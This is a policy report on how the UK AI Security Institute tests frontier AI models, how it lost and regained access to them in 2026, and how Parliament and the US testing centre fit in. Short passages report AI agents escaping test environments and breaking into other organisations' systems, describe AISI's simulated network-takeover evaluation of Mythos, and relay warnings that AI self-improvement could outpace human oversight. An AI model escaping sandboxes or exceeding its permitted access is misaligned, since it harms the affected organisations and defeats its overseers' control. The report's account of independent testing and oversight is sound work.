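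If a company leaves a weakness in place, AISI can warn ministers but can't delay the release. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to evidence given to a Commons committee and summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The last step, publication, is optional. Narayan told MPs that AISI aims to publish results where commercial and security concerns allow. In practice it may publish a detailed account, a few figures or nothing, and it is unclear how much influence the company has over the wording.

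### What the companies keep back

AISI doesn't learn how companies train their leading models. Its testers can see what a model does, but training often explains why. If a model gives no useful help with a biological weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. The second kind of model is more dangerous because someone might find a way round the refusals. AISI can try to do this itself, but if it fails, it can't be sure which kind of model it has. A list of the company's training material would help it find out.

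Companies have a fair reason for secrecy, because the details they withhold could help a rival build a stronger model, but they can share inside information when they choose to. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data and documents so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. When MPs asked about the passages Anthropic had removed from METR's report, White, the company's head in Britain, declined to provide them but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

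The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers some of them. But once a model is public, criminals can download it too, and its maker can't reliably recall it.

### The Mythos test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, so governments wanted someone else to check the claim. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the only government body outside America with access, published its results six days after the announcement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since AISI had the model before its release.

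AISI first tested separate hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve something hidden there. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete one before April 2025.

A real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network. The test attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It took over the network in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never took over the network.

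Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. A model that succeeded anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of the time could plausibly have finished three out of ten. But one success is enough to show that a model can finish the simulation, which no earlier model had done. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the simulation in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that one before.

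The AI Security Institute (AISI) was cautious in interpreting the April results. Its staff had told Mythos to attack and given it access to a simulated network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. They concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had a way in, but they couldn't say for sure whether it would get through good defences. The April version failed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this failure revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial machinery, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers.

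People took AISI's findings seriously partly because it had no product to sell. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI had also been running the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. Anthropic could show that Mythos was good at hacking, but AISI was better placed to say how far ahead it was of other companies' models. Two days after AISI published its findings, ministers cited them in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that attacks no longer required rare expertise.

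AISI's special access also made its findings hard to check, because very few outside researchers had Mythos and could rerun the tests on it.

### How AISI lost access and got it back

The American government began to restrict access to frontier models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The restrictions were temporary. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners it had approved, a source told the reporters behind Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). AISI's turn came in September:

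- 1 September: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it. This is confirmed. It is the first time that Anthropic has left AISI out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
- 24 September: Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US has reviewed them. The report rests on two unnamed people, one of them a senior American official. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately comment, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes.
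- 25 September: a British official, also unnamed, has confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement neither confirms nor denies it.
- By 25 September: AISI's director confirms part of the story on the record, in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne that Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes. Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had Mythos 5.1.
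- 11 October: The Telegraph reports that the Trump administration has dropped its request. The President's spokespeople and the companies don't immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.
- 12 October: Narayan confirms on the record that AISI is testing the "latest generation of models". He names only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

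The White House very probably made the request, though no official has publicly confirmed it. Three unnamed people, including an American official and a British official, said it did. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* also reports that Narayan said in his October speech that Britain had spent weeks working with the American government and the companies "to retain access". This suggests that Britain's access was not secure.

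It is less clear how much access AISI lost. Mythos 5.1 is the only model it is known to have missed. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra around the beginning of September, and ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express noted.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, so it measures how long the public knew about the problem. If the same policy had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the gap in access lasted at least 40 days. AISI may not have regained full access, either. The only model Narayan named is from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. White wrote in December that Anthropic looked forward to continuing its work with AISI, but she didn't mention Mythos 5.1.

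It is also unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it. But the model went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, and The Next Web reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by August the White House was approving the list of members. The White House called participation voluntary. American officials may well have kept AISI off the list, or Anthropic may have left it off to avoid trouble with them. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

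The United States reportedly wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim when a model can find security flaws faster than people can repair them. But British testers had helped to show how dangerous earlier Mythos models were, and a delay leaves Britain less time to prepare its own defences.

### Does AISI go easy on companies to keep its access?

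AISI's work depends on early access to models, and criticising their makers could put that access at risk. Even without a threat or request from a company, a manager at AISI who wanted the next model might soften or delay a finding, and outsiders would have almost no way of noticing.

Companies also lose something if they shut AISI out. In April Anthropic got independent confirmation of a claim that many people might otherwise have dismissed as marketing. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Government testers also know state secrets, and a company has few other people to ask whether its model's advice on building a weapon is accurate.

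This gives AISI some bargaining power, but less than if it were the only credible tester, because a company that can choose among several testers can get much of the credibility without AISI. On 9 September, while British officials were worried about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an evaluator that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

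AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that it doesn't hold back much. But some findings are worse for a company than others. The April report on Mythos was alarming, yet it also confirmed that Anthropic had built the best hacking model AISI had seen, which is unlikely to have hurt sales. AISI showed more independence when it published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, because customers don't want an AI agent that ignores its limits. Even then, Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

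There is only weak evidence that Anthropic withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI in retaliation for that post, although both events happened within the same few months. Anthropic withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States, not just AISI, and pressure from the White House is a simpler explanation. If the White House was responsible, treating Anthropic more gently would not have preserved AISI's access.

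AISI has probably not hidden a serious danger to please a company. Its more basic weakness is that it cannot report on a model it never sees, however blunt it is willing to be. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that legal powers should replace the voluntary approach, though a British law could not stop the US government from forbidding an American company to cooperate.

### Parliament's part

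Parliament had no say in the loss of access or its return. Anthropic withheld the model, perhaps because American officials wanted it to, and British ministers then negotiated in private. Narayan credited the return of access to a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, followed by talks at the United Nations in New York. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He announced the outcome in a speech at Imperial College London. The government doesn't appear to have published the terms, including whether American agencies still see the models first or whether Britain offered anything in return.

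On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Five days later the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the withheld model with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In the remarks LBC quoted, he didn't say why AISI lacked the model or what he would do about it.

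The Commons business committee asked to see AISI in July and waited almost two months for a reply, its chair, Byrne, complained in a letter to AISI's director on 7 September (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI then suggested a date when MPs would be away. The committee also called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a hearing on 13 October to examine whether companies should have to submit models for independent testing before release (LBC, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*). Narayan announced the return of access the day before the hearing.

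Ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, but not for decisions made by Anthropic or the White House. MPs could ask Narayan how hard he had argued with the Americans, but they could not make him reverse a decision he had not made. He came close to admitting this in his October speech, when he called dependence on foreign technology a question of "democratic power", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He argued that if the state can't control the technology, neither can the people it represents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans placed no obligation on AI developers. When Bloomberg asked him how long the new access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

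*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. If the government keeps to its usual 60-day commitment, it will reply by 17 January 2027.

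## What ministers, Parliament and the public can find out

The clearest public confirmation that AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 came in a letter from its director to Liam Byrne, an MP, in September 2026. Ministers had been avoiding the subject. Byrne, who chairs a select committee and had already complained publicly about AISI, got a plainer answer than outsiders have usually got from the institute.

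### What ministers see

Ministers can see more of AISI's work than anyone else outside the institute. According to Parallel Parliament, the government told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI shares its insights with departments to help them manage the risks AI could pose to critical national infrastructure.

In the same answer, the government told MPs that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. It did not give the number or say how many the companies had left unfixed, though a minister could ask AISI for both figures.

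In November 2026 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. Ministers from other departments could use it to challenge AISI's findings or ask why the institute hadn't tested something that worried them. But Cabinet committees meet in private, so Parliament is unlikely to learn whether they do.

### What Parliament has obtained

MPs and peers can ask ministers about AISI, but have learned little from the answers. In October 2025 an MP asked for an assessment of how compulsory testing would affect the risk to the public. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that AISI worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models since it opened. Three months later he refused to say which companies had given AISI their latest models. When the government broke up the science department (DSIT) in July 2026, the peer Tim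 Clement-Jones asked what this would mean for AISI. The minister replied that science and AI increasingly affect all areas of policy, Computer Weekly reported.

Select committees have done a little better, though not always. In February 2025 DSIT wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about AISI's change of name, but the letter arrived ten days after ministers had announced the change, too late for the committee to influence it.

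Byrne's committee, which covers business, wanted to meet AISI to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. After waiting almost two months for a date, Byrne complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He demanded a response by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan, who could tell AISI to cooperate. De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 became public within three weeks of the complaint. The committee doesn't appear to have published a record of any meeting.

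Publicity probably helped Byrne, and Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, used it more deliberately. When she asked Narayan about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic that month, she warned him that she intended to publish both her letter and his response. Publishing a letter like that at least lets the public see if a minister doesn't reply.

No committee appears to have examined whether a particular AISI test was any good. The published letters are about access, appointments and slow replies, which MPs can judge without technical help. A committee could appoint a specialist adviser to assess the tests, but the adviser would soon need results that AISI hasn't published.

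### Accounts and auditors

AISI's spending for 2025–26 is included in DSIT's annual report and accounts, so anyone who wants to know how it divided £66 million between salaries, computing, grants and contractors depends on how much detail the department chose to give. The government abolished DSIT less than four months after that financial year ended, so MPs with questions about the money will presumably have to ask officials who have since moved to other departments.

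Future spending may be even harder to follow. In the November 2026 Budget, ministers committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street announced this as a single sum and didn't give AISI's share. It is also unclear whether the sum includes the £120 million that ministers had promised AISI in October.

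The National Audit Office doesn't appear to have published a study of AISI. Its auditors have limited time, and AISI's £66 million a year is small compared with the Vaccine Taskforce's £4.6 billion. But an audit of AISI would be unusually valuable because the auditors have a legal right to see documents that AISI keeps from everyone else. They could count how many models AISI tested, how long it had with each one and how many of the weaknesses it reported remained at release. They would need outside experts to judge how good the tests were.

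### What freedom of information requests have produced

AISI has always been part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The published requests have mostly been about people and events, and several succeeded only because the requester persisted.

In September 2024 someone asked DSIT for the declared interests of Matt Clifford, who then had a role at AISI, and the investor Saul Klein. The requester described both as shareholders in Faculty, an AI company, who also held government positions. DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) records that the department published Clifford's declaration on the day it replied, then formally withheld it from the requester because it was now public. The department released his appointment letter but withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data. When the requester asked how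 many potential conflicts officials had found in Clifford's other job, reviewing the government's AI plans, the department said it held no total.

The investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported the following January that Clifford's public register left out several AI businesses, including a £40 million investment fund. DSIT refused to publish a full list at the time. The newsletter then obtained one through another information request, and its *Revealed* reports that he had interests in almost 500 technology firms.

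A second requester asked about an invitation-only conference AISI was planning in San Francisco. DSIT answered within a week (*Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference*, 2024). It said the invitations were mainly for staff of companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments, and then for researchers in related fields. It withheld the guests' names as personal data. The requester had asked for the names "and/or the organisations they will represent", but DSIT didn't explain why it couldn't list the organisations. The requester replied that the answer described the researchers without giving the criteria for choosing them. DSIT disclosed more nine days later (*Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2024).

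No published response appears to deal with a request for one of AISI's test reports or its agreements with companies. Anyone who made such a request would probably run into at least one of these exemptions:

- *National security (section 24).* A department can withhold information if national security requires it, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
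- *Security bodies (section 23).* This covers information that comes from GCHQ and similar agencies or relates to them. The department doesn't have to weigh the public interest at all, so much of AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre is probably out of reach.
- *Commercial interests (section 43).* A department can refuse if disclosure would be likely to harm someone's business, again subject to a public interest test. A company could argue that rivals would learn from a report on its unreleased model.

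Two decisions about DSIT suggest that someone requesting information about AISI would struggle to get it, though neither decision concerned AISI. According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the department cited national security for two of the three things a complainant had requested in a case about the 2024 general election. It released one of the two after the complainant went to the Information Commissioner, according to the Commissioner's summary, but the Commissioner did not uphold the complaint about the exemption. In the other case, the department cited commercial interests and the "effective conduct of public affairs" when someone asked for details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. The Commissioner accepted both grounds, according to ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025).

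It might be best to request only a list of the models AISI has tested that are already on sale. Ministers have named several themselves, so they would struggle to argue that naming the rest would be dangerous.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a great deal for a body that works with state secrets. In June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its evaluations, in addition to Inspect, which was already free. It also released RealityTest, a set of tests in five languages that checks whether an AI system identifies itself as an AI when a user asks. Both releases appear in AISI's list of its work.

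| Material | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Research papers and testing software | Anyone |
| The Frontier AI Trends Report, on how abilities are changing across models | Anyone |
| Results for a named model | Anyone, if AISI decides to publish |
| Working details of how to beat a safeguard | The company, and sometimes the American institute |
| Findings that bear on national security | Departments and agencies |
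| Some information on frontier models' abilities | Australia's institute, under a 2026 agreement |

AISI has become more open about individual models. In its first results, in May 2024, it referred to the five models only by colour, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported. Readers could learn that a model had weak safeguards but not who had made it. By April 2026, AISI was naming Mythos and giving the number of attempts and the limits on each.

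The trends report is harder for an outsider to use as a check on AISI, because AISI chose the tests and the models, and some of those models were never public in the form it tested. In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung called the report the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far" of how quickly AI is advancing. That may be true, as few governments publish anything similar.

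AISI also shares information with other governments. *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* describes an agreement under which the two countries' institutes exchange research findings and information on what frontier models can do. Australian testers could therefore become a useful outside check on AISI, but they would report to their own government, probably in private.

### Why AISI keeps secrets, and what that costs

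Some of the secrecy is justified. If AISI published the prompts that produced a recipe for anthrax, other people could use them. It can't always explain why a model's advice on weapons is wrong, because the correction might be a state secret. Test questions also lose their value once they are public. A company might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model would then do better on the test without being any safer.

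Some of these reasons last longer than others. A trick for getting past a safeguard becomes much less dangerous once the company has fixed the weakness, so AISI could often describe it a few months later. Information about building a weapon may have to stay secret for decades. Outsiders can't easily tell whether something is being kept secret for security or because a company wants to avoid embarrassment.

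The main drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders cannot judge whether the work is good. This matters most when AISI finds nothing. If its testers break a safeguard, they can show the company how, and the company can repeat the attack. If they fail, the safeguard may be strong or the testers may have missed something obvious. A minister who reads "we found no serious help with biological weapons" needs to know how hard the testers tried, and only someone who can see the test and understands it can judge that.

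AISI could reduce this problem without publishing anything dangerous. It could state how many people tested each model and for how many days, and let security-cleared outside scientists repeat a sample of its tests. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee takes classified evidence from GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies, but its remit doesn't appear to include AISI.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

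In July 2026 it became harder to tell who should ask these questions. Within days of becoming Prime Minister, Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among three parts of government. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of getting public services to use AI. He also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, and put a new AI Taskforce in it under Lord Vallance.

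The government argued generally that technology isn't a separate sector and that every department should have a share in it, but the UK government's fact sheet gives little reason for moving AISI. It presents the move as part of a "step change" in the civil service's use of AI, which has almost nothing to do with testing frontier models. Burnham made a better case in September. According to LBC, he told MPs that giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government. A dangerous model could concern the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the health department at once, and a body at the centre of government is well placed to bring them together.

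Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT "a mistake" in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government. She argued that DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up and was beginning to work well. It could also consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services, which have now gone to the culture department. She pointed out that the AI minister used to have one department behind him and now has responsibilities split between two. She advised Burnham to demand more clarity about who is responsible for what.

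AISI's own chair was also critical. According to Raconteur, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. People who lead part of a department rarely criticise the Prime Minister's plans in public, but Hogarth could do so more easily than AISI's civil servants because he is an outside investor who spends only a few days a year on the institute. His warning is plausible because AISI's staff could earn far more elsewhere, but outsiders can't check it without figures on who has left.

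City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that the idea for the break-up came from inside the Cabinet Office. If so, the department that proposed the break-up also gained from it. Downing Street and DSIT declined to comment.

Reorganisations also use up time. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that one consultant who works closely with the government didn't expect to get anything done before September or October. The disruption may partly excuse AISI's slow reply to Byrne, whose committee asked for a meeting in July, the month AISI lost its department. AISI then changed directors in August.

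### Who answers for AISI now

Narayan is the minister to ask first. He is minister of state for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and he attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Byrne and Onwurah both treated him as responsible, and he announced the return of AISI's access to new models. But Ball wrote in July that it wasn't clear how much of the government's AI work Narayan would oversee from day to day.

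Burnham is responsible too, and more directly than earlier prime ministers were. AISI now sits in the part of government that serves him, he chairs the Cabinet committee on AI, and he has made AISI's warnings part of his foreign policy. MPs can question him weekly in the Commons. Select committee chairs can also question him at length in the Liaison Committee, but only a few times a year, and those sessions cover everything the government does.

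It is less clear which committee should scrutinise AISI. Commons committees mostly follow departments, and the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers the Cabinet Office, but it doesn't appear to have published anything on AISI since the move. The science committee knows the subject best and was still writing to Narayan in September, but its department no longer exists. The business committee has pressed AISI hardest and called in November for a regulator. It has since added "Innovation, Science" to its name to match the new business department. Narayan also serves in that department, but AISI isn't part of it.

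Three committees could therefore claim a role in scrutinising AISI, and select committees are free to follow a subject across departments. But each may examine only the part relevant to its own inquiry and assume that another committee is covering the rest. The Commons could avoid this by naming a lead committee.

Even AISI's own website was out of date. On 30 November, four months after the move, its footer still described the institute as part of the abolished department, while its page on the government's main site placed it in the Cabinet Office. The mistake is small and has no bearing on AISI's science, but a member of the public could easily have sent a complaint or information request to a department that no longer existed.

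### The letter to Burnham

AISI's most important public statement of the year appeared on the page with the old footer. It was a four-page letter about the growing risks from AI, which two of AISI's leaders, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November. Downing Street published it at Burnham's request the next afternoon, the same day he appeared before the Liaison Committee.

They were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. (Companies already use AI to develop their next models.) They judged in their letter that full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability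 to oversee and control it. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, drawing on a Politico report, adds that the signs of self-improvement may appear only once it has begun.

AISI's measurements support part of this. Its researchers had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At eight months per doubling, the tasks get almost three times as long in a year, and at five months they get more than five times as long. These figures support the claim that AI is improving quickly at hacking, but they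 are much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because building a better AI model also takes other skills.

The letter benefited the public. De Zoete and Burnikell put their names to an alarming judgement and admitted how unsure they were of it. If Burnham does little about the risks, MPs can quote it back at him. Other researchers can check the doubling times over the next year, though "a lot closer" is too vague to prove wrong.

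But by publishing the letter, AISI was not holding itself to account. Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain its own conduct, and de Zoete and Burnikell mostly explained the conduct of AI companies and the state of the technology. They didn't have to account for the tests AISI had run that year, the models it had missed or the mistakes it had made. No one outside government had a right to the letter, and Burnham could have kept it private.

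The document did more to hold Burnham to account than it did to hold AISI to account, because he had to discuss it in front of MPs. The MPs had little or no time to study it first, since Downing Street put it online at about 3.25 that afternoon. Burnham was also the wrong witness for questions about how AISI had reached its conclusions. A committee would have to call de Zoete and Burnikell to ask those questions, and under the government's rules they would be giving evidence on behalf of ministers.

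## The American institute and control by the White House

The American institute has a weaker position in its government than AISI has in Britain's. Without a vote in Congress, between April and October 2026 it lost two directors and had to stop publishing some of its test results, and the White House reportedly planned to take over its senior staff.

### A small office in the standards agency

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards with industry. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House adviser, became the institute's first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

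NIST was a sensible place for a testing body, because its scientists specialise in measurement and companies are used to working with it. But the institute sits several levels below the president. Its director answers to NIST's director, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists mainly to promote economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the institute to another department, because growth and safety can conflict.

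Like AISI, the institute tests unreleased models only by agreement with their makers. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave it access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover other leading companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and Commerce said it had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. The same month, Commerce removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without saying why.

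Congress gives the institute about $10 million a year. In 2026 the institute had about $15 million, because it also spent half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used for its salaries, or roughly six times the American institute's 2026 funding and nine times its regular budget.

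The American institute probably has a few dozen staff, since Transformer put AISI's staff at more than three times the American total. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider the team some of the best technical experts in Washington. NIST has also looked for guest researchers and non-profit partners, according to its page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

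The difference in size may affect what the two institutes find. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from the American institute. This is only suggestive, because the Americans may have found weaknesses that they or the companies kept private.

### Two new names

President Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. That June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had never been able to limit anyone, because companies could ignore its findings, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

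CAISI kept testing American models after it was renamed, but it also took on a more openly competitive task. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. In September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The comparisons of cost and adoption suggest that CAISI's concerns went beyond safety.

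The second renaming is less informative about CAISI because it was part of a wider change in government terminology. In September 2026 Trump decided that artificial intelligence should be known as "super intelligence". An executive order then required federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (We use the older abbreviation for both periods.) The AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, changed its name in the same way.

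NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, on CAISI's website, now describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems, while AISI usually presents its main job as informing the government.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out within four days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

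According to Mitchell, Commerce said it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the joining process. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

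The Post's account is more convincing because it explains the timing. Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind, and departments rarely replace a new director in his first week without one. But Burns's online profile showed that he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, so Commerce must have known about his work there. The objection to his past most likely came from the White House rather than Commerce.

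A director who had just left Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when CAISI tested the company's models. Commerce could have asked him to sell any shares and stay out of those tests, much as Britain's science department did with Hogarth. Neither account mentions anyone discussing this.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had called him "the next Director". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. The administration did not say why he had left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns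 After Just Three Months*.

Arvind Raman, who had started as NIST's director only three weeks earlier, then became acting head of CAISI as well. MeriTalk's *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director* describes him as a former dean of engineering at Purdue University whose research covers microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. The Senate had confirmed him in May as director of NIST, not as head of CAISI.

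The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. CAISI still didn't have one on 8 November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The department doesn't appear to have announced anyone since, so Raman was presumably still in charge in early December.

AISI had an interim director too, until August, but he didn't have a whole standards agency to run at the same time.

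### The order of 2 June

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the leading role in testing frontier models to other agencies. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a new process:

1. The three agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
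2. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Companies may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the company choose those partners together.

The process is voluntary, and under the order's terms nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. The order does not mention CAISI. Commerce, through NIST, is only one of the bodies that the three agencies must consult. The White House added Commerce late. The May draft left it out, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

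There is a good argument for involving the NSA, which knows more about hacking than a standards agency does and can keep the results secret. The case for involving the Treasury and CISA is weaker. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks, and reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump. The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities, not biological weapons.

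The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. MeriTalk reported that the White House did not say publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

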